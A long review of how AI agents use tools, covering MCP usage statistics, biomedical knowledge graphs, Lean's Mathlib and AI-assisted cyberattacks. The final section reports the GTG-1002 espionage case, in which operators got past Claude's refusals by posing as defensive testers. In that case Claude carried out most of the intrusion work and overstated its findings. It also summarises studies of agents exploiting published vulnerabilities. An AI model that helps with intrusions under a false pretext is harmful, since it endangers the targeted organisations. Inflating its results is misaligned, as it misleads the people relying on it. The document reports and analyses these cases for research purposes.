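Stein (2026) studied public tools in *How are AI agents used?*, a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. He searched Smithery and the code-hosting site GitHub for servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Removing duplicates, unpopular projects and false matches left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

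A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and simulations, analyse information or make plans. Action tools change something outside the model, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance. Human experts agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

Perception tools made up about half of what developers published, and action tools 36%. But action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 24% at the start of the period to 65% at the end, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study (Stein's paper gives 27% for the start). Most of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These are hard to classify by risk because the same mouse click could open a recipe or approve a payment.

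#### Rating the consequences

To estimate how much harm a mistaken action could do, Stein matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's money or reputation. Stein used the answers to rate the occupations the tools support on a scale from 0 to 100, counting scores above 75 as high-stakes and scores below 50 as low-stakes.

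Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the general pattern.

This method rates the job, though, so its ratings don't measure the danger of an individual tool. A program that formats a financial manager's report could get the same rating as one that transfers money. Stein notes that the medical tools he found could process images but not authorise prescriptions. The ratings are still useful for deciding where to look more closely.

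#### Payments and AI-written servers

The number of servers able to make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 in January 2026, according to the institute's summary. Many of the new ones handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. Stein counted 1,578 payment servers in February 2026, about 34 times as many as in January 2025. Public tools as a whole grew about 36-fold over the same months, so payment servers seem to have grown at about the same rate. Their absolute number still matters to financial regulators, and the institute did this work with the Bank of England.

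Agents also help build the tools that other agents use. The share of new servers showing signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 55% in January 2026. Stein looked for traces such as a coding agent's name in a project's history or a coding agent's settings file. This method misses servers whose developers removed these traces. It also requires only one trace, so a server where an agent fixed a typo counts the same as one that an agent wrote.

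### What a download does and does not show

The download figures come from PyPI and NPM, the main public package registries for Python and JavaScript. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to these registries. Downloads count installations, so a person who installs a server and calls it a thousand times adds one download, and an automated system that reinstalls it daily adds one every day. Remote servers, which need no installation, may not appear in the figures.

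The number of actual calls can be far higher. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, reports more than five million tool calls every working day through its MCP server. Usually only a server's operator has such figures, and few operators publish them.

The 65% figure also depends on Stein's assumption that each installation of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. If one person installs a browser server with 20 action tools and another installs a weather server with one perception tool, the method records 20 uses of action tools and one of a perception tool, even if both people use their servers equally. Some of the rise in action tools may therefore reflect how many tools the popular browser servers contain.

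The direction of the trend is still plausible. In September 2025, O'Reilly (2025) ranked 2,874 servers by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to bookmark. The top ten held 45.7% of all the stars and included two browser-control projects. Stars are a weak sign of use, but they don't depend on how many tools a server has.

The studies also differ on what the tools are for, though much of the gap probably comes from how they label them. Stein classified 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads as software and IT. Tang and colleagues classified only 15% of tools as software development, but they have separate categories for infrastructure, data, security, the web and AI, most of which Stein would count as IT.

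### How tools combine

Counting tools one by one can also understate what an agent can do, because an agent can combine them. Suppose a user asks whether to take an umbrella to an appointment that starts in ten minutes. Neither a calendar tool nor a weather tool can answer this alone. With both, the agent can look up the appointment's location in the calendar and then check the weather there. Nobody had to design the two tools to work together, because the model passes the result from one to the other.

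The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. An agent with five tools has 10 pairs, and one with 20 has 190. Most pairs are useless, but a reviewer who approves each tool separately can miss a pair that matters. Attackers can also chain ordinary tools.

For *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), the AI company Cohere collected 696,291 tools from seven directories in May 2026 and found that only 2.6% could carry out a whole task from O\*NET. Many of the others handled a smaller piece of a recognised task. Most tools can therefore do little alone, but an agent could combine several of them to finish a task. Cohere also had no access to the servers that companies build for internal use, and it calls the 2.6% a floor.

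*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark with 220 tools on 36 real servers, tests whether agents can do this kind of chaining. One of its tasks begins by asking about the distance between the two most populous American cities, so the agent must identify the cities before it can compare distances. The instructions never name the tools, and the list of tools given to the agent includes some it doesn't need. A model grades each answer against a list of facts the answer should contain.

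Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, reported in an early round of results that Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62.3% of the tasks. Tang and colleagues later ran four GPT models on 100 of the tasks, counting an answer as a pass if it covered at least three-quarters of the required facts, and the models passed between 58% and 67%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these scores are not the current limit. In these tests, capable models with working tools still failed to combine the tools on about a third of the tasks or more.

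### When tools get in each other's way

Adding tools can also make an agent less effective, even when each tool is reasonable by itself. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* calls this problem tool-space interference. An affected agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail outright.

Microsoft's example is an agent that can reach GitHub through a web browser, the command line or GitHub's own MCP server. The agent has to choose one before each step, and the three do not share their state. If it switches to a different branch (a separate line of work on the code) in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. An agent that overlooks this may edit the wrong version even though every tool worked correctly.

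Microsoft's researchers examined 1,470 servers in 2025 to see how common the conditions for interference are. Most had four tools or fewer, but GitHub's had 91 and the largest had 256. OpenAI was then advising developers to aim for fewer than 20 tools at a time. The researchers also found 775 tools whose names clashed with another's, and 32 servers had a tool called `search`. If an agent connects to two of those servers, a call to `search` is ambiguous. Some harnesses report an error, while Claude Code avoids the ambiguity by adding a prefix to each tool's name.

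Tool results can cause problems, as tool names can. Half of the tools the researchers managed to call returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned an average of 557,766, more than GPT-5's entire context window. Servers also failed to flag many errors. A language model judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results without an error flag described an error in their text. An agent could mistake such a message for a real answer. Some of these errors may come from the test itself, since it ran automatically and many servers require a login.

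The survey shows that the conditions for interference are common, but it did not measure how much interference hurts agents' performance. Tang and colleagues came closer by adding random tools to the lists for their 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, which started with about 15 tools each. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 61% of the tasks with the original lists, 64% with 30 extra tools and 54% with 50 extra. The small rise is probably due to chance, and part of the fall might be too. But the average share of required facts in its answers also dropped, from 76% with the original lists to 70% with 50 extra tools. Random tools are easier to ignore than near-copies of the right one, so adding similar tools could hurt performance more.

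Retrieving a shortlist of tools first can prevent some of this. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and can also call MCP tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 24.9% to 18.0% without the step that selected relevant tools. The shortlist has to contain the right tools, however. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) tested 12 models on 95 everyday tasks with 527 tools and found that retrieving the right ones was the main bottleneck.

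Microsoft recommends formal namespaces, which would distinguish tools with identical names and let an agent choose a category before choosing a tool. Tang and colleagues similarly let GPT-5.6 Luna work down through their categories instead of reading one long list. This raised its pass rate by 9 points with the original tools and by 12 points with 50 extra tools, but made no difference with 30 extra. Because the results are so inconsistent, repeated runs on more tasks are needed to determine how much the categories help.

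## Research databases, knowledge graphs and a mathematics library as agent tools

Anyone can publish an MCP server, and the official registry verifies the publisher's name but doesn't examine the tools. Scientists and mathematicians have spent decades building collections with stricter entry rules, including databases of drugs and diseases, analysis software, and a library of computer-checked proofs. These collections help an agent most when a task depends on links, facts or settings that the model has not learned, and may not help when the model can already answer correctly without them.

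### Following links from a disease to a drug

Many tests of medical agents use PrimeKG, a knowledge graph published in 2023. According to *LogosKG* (2026), it combines 20 biomedical resources and describes 17,080 diseases through about four million relationships. *DrKGC* (2025) uses part of it to test drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. That part has four types of link, which connect drugs to the diseases they treat, drugs to the proteins they act on, proteins (or their genes) to diseases, and proteins to each other. Here are a few facts in this form about imatinib, a cancer drug:

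| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| imatinib | indication | chronic myeloid leukaemia |
| imatinib | target | ABL1 (a protein) |
| imatinib | target | KIT (a protein) |
| KIT | associated with | gastrointestinal stromal tumour |

Suppose a researcher asks an agent which existing drugs might treat gastrointestinal stromal tumour, a rare cancer of the digestive tract, and the graph has no indication link for it. The agent matches the disease's name to an entry in the graph. It then follows "associated with" links back to proteins, including KIT, and "target" links back from those proteins to drugs, including imatinib. Doctors did discover this use, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved imatinib for a type of leukaemia in 2001 and for this tumour in 2002.

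The path is only a lead, because these four links leave out the direction of each effect. KIT is usually overactive in this tumour and imatinib blocks it, so the drug helps. An identical path could connect a disease to a drug that makes it worse. The agent has to check the direction in another source, such as a paper or a more detailed database. It could also follow links between proteins to find more candidates, but the longer the path, the weaker the reason to expect the drug to work.

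Some drug-repurposing systems therefore combine the graph with text. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) trains one model on PrimeKG's links to predict missing indications. Separately, a language model breaks the disease down into its mechanisms and suggests drugs that act on them, which can bring in knowledge the graph lacks. *DrugReason* (2026) gives its model graph paths and written definitions for each drug-disease pair.

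### How much the links help

*Knowledge Graphs as Files* (October 2026) has the clearest recent ablation, comparing an agent that has four ready-made graph tools with one that gets the graph as plain files and writes its own Python programs to search them. The score is the share of questions for which the agent's top answer is correct.

Removing the links lowered accuracy sharply, even though the agent could still read the entries, and most of the drop was on two of the question sets, MAG and Prime. Prime appears to be the set that *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) describes as derived from PrimeKG and other open medical databases. On these two sets together, the agent with the files and Python scored 80.0%. The agent with the ready-made tools scored 76.7%, or 78.4% when it could combine those tools in its own code. An agent that could search the files but not run Python did worse than the ready-made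 tools on every set.

These question sets test whether an agent can find things in a graph, so they favour agents that have one. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) instead tested models with and without PrimeKG on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and concluded that a graph helps only with knowledge the models weren't trained on. This makes sense because exams cover textbook facts, and the models were trained on textbooks. A graph is more likely to help with a recent trial result or a hospital's internal data.

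The same study shows that an agent can easily get nothing from a good database. At first, none of its queries returned results because the model invented names for the entries. The researchers added a search that matched names by similarity and gave the model examples showing which way the links run. After that, 82% of queries returned results, though not necessarily useful ones.

*Open Biomedical Knowledge Graphs at Scale* (2026) also found that the interface matters. It tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 40 questions about drugs, trials and biological pathways. Alone, the model answered about 30 correctly (75%). It answered about 34 correctly (85%) when it wrote its own database queries using a description of the graph's structure, and about 39 (98%) with ready-made MCP tools. About five of the nine extra correct answers therefore came from easier access to the same data.

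GPT-4o did better with ready-made tools, whereas the agent in *Knowledge Graphs as Files* did better with code it wrote itself. The newer agent could write a program, look at the result and revise it, which probably explains much of the difference. Very small models may not benefit from either approach. In *PrimeKG-CL* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model scored zero without the graph and at most 0.015 with it, where 1 is perfect. The scoring rewards exact names, so some of those failures may be answers in the wrong form.

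### When the graph is wrong

An agent that relies on a graph also inherits its errors. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) compared the knowledge graph PrimeKG with what doctors prescribed in 183,950 hospital admissions. For each drug-condition pair, it calculated how the odds of prescribing the drug changed when the patient had the condition.

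PrimeKG's indications matched doctors' prescribing well. Their mean log odds ratio was +1.13, which means that having the condition typically multiplied the odds of getting the drug by about three. For drug-condition pairs with no label in the graph, the mean was +0.08, or almost no change. PrimeKG also lists contraindications, drugs that people with a condition should avoid. Their mean was +0.12, so overall, doctors did not avoid prescribing them.

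The researchers then looked for individual contraindications where prescribing followed the same pattern in two separate halves of the patients. Doctors avoided the drug for 649 of these contraindications, but prescribing contradicted the graph for 1,817. Many of those 1,817 may still be sound, because doctors sometimes knowingly give a risky drug and monitor the patient. Others are mistakes. For example, PrimeKG lists the blood thinner fondaparinux as contraindicated in a dangerous reaction to heparin, another blood thinner, but fondaparinux is a standard treatment for that reaction.

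A language model followed the contradicted links about as readily as the corroborated ones. So an agent checking treatments for this reaction could rule out a suitable drug and cite a respected database as its reason, when the same model might have answered correctly without the graph.

### Turning scientific software into agent tools

Chemists built some of the first scientific agents by hand. For the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, a tester connected the model to tools for searching papers, looking up molecules, planning syntheses and checking what suppliers sell. The agent looked for purchasable alternatives to a known cancer drug, and OpenAI noted that the same combination of tools could help someone seeking dangerous compounds. ChemCrow, published the next month, equipped GPT-4 with 18 tools chosen by chemists and used a robotic laboratory to make an insect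 repellent. Chemists preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 alone, but GPT-4 could not reliably judge the difference or recognise its own wrong answers. In *Tooling or Not Tooling?* (2024), Botao Yu and colleagues built a similar agent with 29 tools. The tools helped with specialised jobs such as predicting the products of a reaction, but not consistently with exam-style questions, where sound reasoning mattered more.

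Wrapping tools by hand is slow, so later projects standardised or automated it. Shen and colleagues describe ToolUniverse, which gives agents a common way to use more than 1,000 scientific models, datasets, web services and software packages. *TxAgent* (2025), an agent for questions about medical treatment, draws its tools from this collection. Paper2Agent converts a research paper and its code into an agent that can answer questions and rerun the paper's methods.

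#### SkillFoundry

Shen and colleagues' own system, SkillFoundry, produces skills rather than tools alone. It keeps a map of scientific fields and looks for areas with plenty of software and documentation but few tested skills. From each source, it extracts the method's purpose, required inputs and software, steps and expected outputs. It then packages this information with scripts, examples and a record of where it came from.

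Before adding a skill to the library, SkillFoundry runs it and tests on synthetic data whether it handles all the inputs it is supposed to accept and gives stable results. If the skill is meant for a computing cluster, SkillFoundry also tests it on one. The system can also compare an agent's work with and without the skill, and rewrite the skill if it makes little difference. Finally, it searches two public skill registries for an equivalent. It found none for 71.1% of the skills in the library.

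Shen and colleagues tested the library on MoSciBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis. Skills raised the average score from 61.2% to 66.7% under the scoring rule in the benchmark's code, and from 43.9% to 53.1% under the rule in its paper. Scores rose on five of the six datasets and stayed the same on the other. Judging by the percentages, each dataset has only about 15 questions, so a typical gain was one or two questions. The researchers also report only one score for each condition.

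A test on one specific method is more informative. Biomni, a general biomedical agent, has many tools and databases, but not scDRS, a program that identifies which cells are relevant to a trait. Shen and colleagues asked Biomni to run scDRS on height data three times with a SkillFoundry skill and three times without. With the skill, two runs matched the experts' results exactly, and the average error fell from 0.11 to 0.02. Without it, Biomni often left out a setting that filters the data, so the program scored noisy genes. Six runs are very few, but the cause of the failure is clear, and the skill supplied the missing setting.

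On another task, labelling cell types in heart tissue, a new skill raised Codex's accuracy from 68.5% to 82.9%. SpatialAgent, which has tools that experts chose for this kind of work, reached 87.1%. It also used a reference dataset of labelled cells, which Codex lacked, so the remaining gap may have little to do with the quality of the skill.

#### Resource2Skill

Tutorials and videos hold much of the know-how that manuals omit. *Resource2Skill* (Fan, Di and colleagues, 2026) converts them, along with articles, code and finished examples, into skills that can include screenshots as well as text and code. Before admitting a skill, the system checks that it is complete, has a traceable source, isn't a duplicate, is consistent across its text, images and code, and that its code is in a runnable form. The tests cover office and creative software rather than science, but the method would suit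 any program people learn by watching someone use it.

Fan and colleagues gave four GPT models 80 tasks in each of seven areas, such as spreadsheets, slides, technical drawing and music. Skills raised the average score from 45.0% to 56.8%. AI judges scored the work without knowing which system had produced it. Their scores alone would be weak evidence, given how GPT-4 performed as a judge in the ChemCrow study, but people also preferred the work done with skills in 85.5% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

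One area, Unreal Engine 5 (software for building 3D worlds), raised the average gain. Skills added 32 to 39 points there, partly because agents without them often produced work so poor that it counted as zero. The average gain in the other six areas was about eight points. A better harness also raised scores without the skill library. The same models scored 50.5% in Codex's harness, which reduced the library's advantage to about six points.

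### How a prover reuses a theorem from Mathlib

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains definitions and proved theorems that anyone can use in a new proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants formalised the prime number theorem, a result about how common primes are. The theorem is more than a century old, but the smaller results they added to Mathlib in the process are now available for other proofs.

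Suppose an agent is proving something about k(k + 1)/2 and needs to show that k(k + 1) is even. It can search Mathlib by the form of the statement or by a description in ordinary language, such as "the product of consecutive numbers is even". Either search might find `Nat.even_mul_succ_self`, the theorem that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n. The agent cites the theorem by name in its proof, and Lean substitutes k for n and confirms that the result is what this step requires.

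If the agent picks a theorem about n(n − 1) instead, Lean rejects the step and shows the mismatch, so the agent can try again. A wrong search result therefore does much less harm with Mathlib than with a medical graph. The agent can try a dozen doubtful theorems and lose only time, because Lean will not accept a proof that uses a theorem that does not fit.

#### What retrieval adds to a prover

LeanDojo, published in 2023, was an early measurement of how much searching a library helps a theorem prover. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues trained a prover that searched Mathlib for useful theorems before each step. It proved 51.2% of a random set of test theorems, compared with 47.6% for the same kind of model without the search. On a harder set, where each proof needed at least one theorem that no training proof had used, it proved 26.3%, compared with 23.2% without the search.

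Those three or four points measure only the gain from search, and Mathlib contributed much more overall. The model without search had also trained on Mathlib's proofs, so it could use many theorems from memory, and Lean could still check them against the whole library. A prover with no Mathlib at all would have had to prove the properties of numbers from scratch.

Search quality still affects how well newer systems perform. In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025), Thomas Zhu and colleagues built a tool that picks theorems from Mathlib and passes them to automatic provers. It solved 21% more goals with their method of choosing theorems than with earlier methods. This result compares search methods, so it doesn't show how much today's strongest models gain from searching at all. Those models have probably memorised more of Mathlib than LeanDojo's model did, but they still need to look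 up recent additions and exact names.

### What Lean's check covers

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel is sound, any theorem it accepts follows from Lean's axioms. An agent can therefore build on a Mathlib theorem without reading its proof or trusting its author. PrimeKG has no equivalent check, because no program can derive a drug's effects from axioms.

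The kernel does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives the example of a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Human experts review Mathlib's definitions to catch such errors.

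Outside Mathlib, that review is often missing. The AI company Axiom used an AI-written library called Tau Ceti to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which has one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The meaning of the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most complicated groups. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would tend to make the theorem false.

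A passing check also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow did not match its Lean version. An AI system asked to translate a flawed argument into Lean can produce a different argument that works. The theorem still holds, as Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also accept in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*.

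The kernel can have bugs. One that was fixed in July 2026 could have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted (Lean, 2026). A separately written checker did not have that bug, though it had recently had one of its own. Mathematicians now run several independent checkers on important results.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Mathlib

The largest test of Mathlib so far came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, have a real part of one half, apart from a known set of trivial zeros.

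The statement of the problem came from Mathlib. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added the zeta function, a wider family of related functions and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to the library. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which is about primes in regularly spaced sequences of numbers. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the problem, so when the proof arrived, people did not have to argue over whether Alpöge had stated the problem correctly.

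This helped them check 17 million lines of code in about a day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were identical to the official copies, which rules out an altered definition (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

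Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, but most of the proof is new. The project has 175,187 files of its own, 21 times as many as Mathlib. It adds no axioms to Lean's standard three, so any published result it needed that Mathlib lacked had to be proved within the project. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the release.

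Sutherland's files also give a rough minimum for the share of the proof that came from existing libraries. The full proof has 1,468,418 declarations, meaning definitions, theorems and the smaller items that Lean generates from them. Stating the five main theorems takes 51,692 declarations, essentially all from Mathlib and the software beneath it. That is about 3.5% of the total, excluding library theorems used only in the proof. Counting declarations is a crude measure, since one general theorem from Mathlib may contribute more to the proof than thousands of small calculations.

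File counts are no better, because they depend heavily on how someone writes the proof. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that this version proved the same five theorems and passed all the checks. The new version has 794 files, a tenth as many as Mathlib, while the original had 21 times as many as Mathlib.

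The shared definitions also make the new proof reusable. Maier reports that people combined it with an existing Lean formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. They did not have to translate either one into a new form, presumably because both use Mathlib's definitions.

### Structure, checking, coverage and upkeep

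PrimeKG, SkillFoundry's library and Mathlib are all well organised, but an agent can rely on them for different things.

| | PrimeKG | SkillFoundry's library | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Labelled links between named things | Instructions and scripts with stated inputs and outputs | Exact definitions and theorems that build on each other |
| Checking | Mostly depends on the source databases | Automated tests that a skill runs and gives stable results | Computer check of every proof and human review of definitions |
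| Coverage | 17,080 diseases | 286 skills in 27 scientific fields | Broad, with gaps in advanced subjects |
| Upkeep | Someone must merge the sources again when they change | The system repairs, merges or removes skills as it adds others | Contributors revise the library continually |

Strict checking tends to slow coverage. Mathlib still lacks definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. According to Xena, a proposed statement in another repository needed more than 10,000 additional lines. AI could fill such gaps quickly, but Avigad and colleagues warn against doing so in bulk. For example, they think Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines, probably has little lasting value. Nobody doubted the theorem, so the formal version is useful only if people can build on it.

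They describe a similar case in which the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on the densest way to pack spheres. The mathematicians already working on the project found it easier to discard the resulting code and start again, with help from AI, than to clean it up. Agents may tolerate messy code better than people do, but they also have to search it, and thousands of narrow theorems written for one proof could make it hard to find the general one they need.

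Mathlib and PrimeKG also differ in upkeep. If contributors to Mathlib rename a theorem or change a definition, an older proof that depends on it usually stops compiling, so its owner notices and has to update the proof or keep using the old version of the library. An outdated drug warning in PrimeKG produces no error, so an agent can keep repeating it until someone compares the graph with newer evidence.

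Version changes can still prevent checkers from verifying a correct proof. Alpöge's proof was written for Lean 4.33.1, and some checkers supplied with version 4.36.0 could not process it. One of them accepted the proof after volunteers used a newer build.

Licensing may make even well-checked material hard to reuse. *DrKGC* lists PrimeKG under a public-domain licence, so anyone can copy it, correct it or build it into an agent. Alpöge's original archive had no licence, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a website that maps the proof's files. The site therefore stores only file names and counts, and loads the code from someone else's copy.

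## Open-source security tools and vulnerability catalogues in AI-run attacks

Computer security also has large public collections, which an agent can use to attack or protect systems. Some list known flaws, and others hold tools that test for those flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had connected Claude to such tools and used it to break into several organisations. Researchers can't tell from an account of a real attack how much the tools contributed, so they have tried to measure their effect by running agents with and without the tools.

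### Why defenders publish flaws and the tools to exploit them

The main catalogue is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the American non-profit MITRE launched in 1999. Each entry gives a flaw a number and a short description, usually with the affected versions of the software. Before CVE, security companies often had their own names for the same flaw, so a hospital's IT staff could struggle to tell whether a scanner's warning and a supplier's update concerned the same problem. With a shared number, they can match the two. Since 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has kept a shorter list of flaws that attackers are already using, with deadlines for federal agencies to fix them.

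The tools are mostly for penetration testing, which is attacking a computer system with permission to find its weaknesses. Metasploit, first released in 2003, is a public collection of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of particular flaws. Kali Linux is a free operating system that comes with hundreds of security tools.

Security testers need working exploits because a catalogue entry doesn't show whether a flaw can be exploited on a particular machine. For example, a server may run an affected version of some software with the vulnerable feature switched off. Testers can find out by trying the exploit, then try it again after an update to confirm that the fix worked. But the same exploit works just as well for someone without permission, and its author usually can't tell who has downloaded it.

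### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the operation, it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

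The group ran several copies of Claude Code at once. Human operators chose the targets, and Claude looked for weaknesses, tested them, and sorted through stolen data after a break-in. The operators stepped in at a few points, for instance to approve exploiting a weakness Claude had found. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

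Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators claimed to work for security companies and to be running defensive tests. The claim was plausible because legitimate testers use the same tools for much the same tasks.

According to Anthropic, the operation relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", including network scanners and password crackers. The group's own code mostly connected the parts of the system. MCP servers let Claude run the tools, and other software tracked each intrusion and passed results from one stage to the next. Anthropic concludes that attackers increasingly gain their abilities by combining ordinary tools rather than inventing new ones.

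Claude also made things up. It often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic describes this need as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

#### What outside experts doubted

Several security researchers thought the report claimed too much. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more cooperation from AI models than everyone else did. Others compared the AI to Metasploit, which made hackers' work easier without transforming what they could do. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the report for lacking indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them.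 He also expected existing detection systems to work on the attackers' tools, since these were public.

Those traces would have helped outsiders check the account. MITRE has an entry for the campaign in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but the entry draws on Anthropic's report and so adds no independent confirmation.

The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not explain what it counted. If it counted individual actions, a thousand routine scans could outweigh one decision about whom to attack, although the decision matters more. Anthropic also first reported that the attack made thousands of requests per second, but soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person to have typed each request, but it is weaker evidence that the model exercised judgement, since ordinary scripts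 can work at that speed.

The critics mostly doubted how independent and how capable the model was. They largely accepted that the tools were public, but no one can tell from this case how much those tools contributed. The group might have done nearly as well with a few basic programs and code that Claude wrote.

### The 2024 test of published descriptions

In April 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested how much catalogue entries alone help an AI agent. They gave a GPT-4 agent 15 known flaws to exploit in a test environment, along with a command line, a web browser and a few other general tools. Erdem (2026) recounts in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* that the agent exploited 87% of the flaws (13 of 15) when it had their public descriptions and 7% (1 of 15) when it didn't.

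Without the vulnerability description, the agent had to work out which of many possible weaknesses the software had. It identified the right one only about a third of the time, and even then it usually failed to exploit it.

The catalogue description helped GPT-4 a great deal but did not help the other models tested. Fang and colleagues gave the same information to GPT-3.5 and several open models, and none of them exploited any of the flaws. Two public security scanners, one of them Metasploit, also exploited none when run without a language model.

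Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, questioned whether the agent had worked out the attacks by itself. Public exploits for many of the flaws were easy to find, and the agent could search the web. If it copied them, the experiment is weaker evidence of GPT-4's skill and stronger evidence of the value of public repositories, because the description would have worked partly as a search term for finished code. The experiment didn't test the agent with the description but without web access, so the results don't show whether it copied the attacks or worked them out.

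### Taking away the knowledge base

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is a much larger comparison of 13 open-source systems built for automated penetration testing, with two general coding agents as baselines. Each system attempted 22 web security challenges twice, nearly always with the same DeepSeek model in the main comparison. A success earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum score of 130. More than 15 researchers spent over four months reading the logs.

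Several of the systems had a knowledge base, a built-in library of notes on attack methods and sometimes code. When the researchers removed it from six of them, three scored clearly higher, by 15, 7 and 6 points. A fourth gained one point, and the other two lost 6 and 4 points.

Most of these differences are small enough to be luck. The 7-point change, for instance, is two extra successes in 44 runs. Identical runs can vary considerably. Erdem ran each of four models 100 times against the same deliberately vulnerable server, and GPT-4o-mini broke into all of the server's services in 56 runs. At that rate, two attempts would both fail about one time in five. The 15-point change is harder to attribute to luck because it represents seven extra successes.

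Peng and colleagues found that that system kept following the example passwords in its library at login pages instead of exploring for itself. Without the examples, it found the right login details. In other systems, the agent wasted time on a type of attack from the library that did not suit the target. One agent had the right idea but concluded that it was wrong after reading notes that only partly covered it.

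The agents also seldom looked anything up, and even a good library can't help much if an agent rarely reads it. One system consulted its library in half its runs and another in about a fifth, usually only once or so. Liu and colleagues found that agents often left ordinary skills unopened too.

#### When a specific entry helped

A library made a clear difference in one challenge, which involved a published flaw in a common web server. In 25 of the 30 runs across all 15 systems, the agent matched the server's version to the right CVE entry, usually from memory and in its first reply after seeing the version. But only eight of those 25 runs succeeded, because in the other 17 the agent failed to develop a complete attack.

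Only one system succeeded both times. Its library contained tested code for that exact flaw, and it failed both times once the researchers removed the library. Those two failures account for the whole 4-point drop in its score. The example is narrow, since the library happened to match the challenge exactly, but it suggests that entries are useful when they supply working code, because the model already knew roughly what was in the catalogue.

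This differs from the 2024 result, in which a description alone seemed to be enough. GPT-4 may have found finished exploits online, as Rohlf suspected. The tasks also differed in that the version number pointed to the flaw in Peng and colleagues' challenge, whereas Fang's agent had no similar clue without the descriptions.

#### More tools, and plain coding agents

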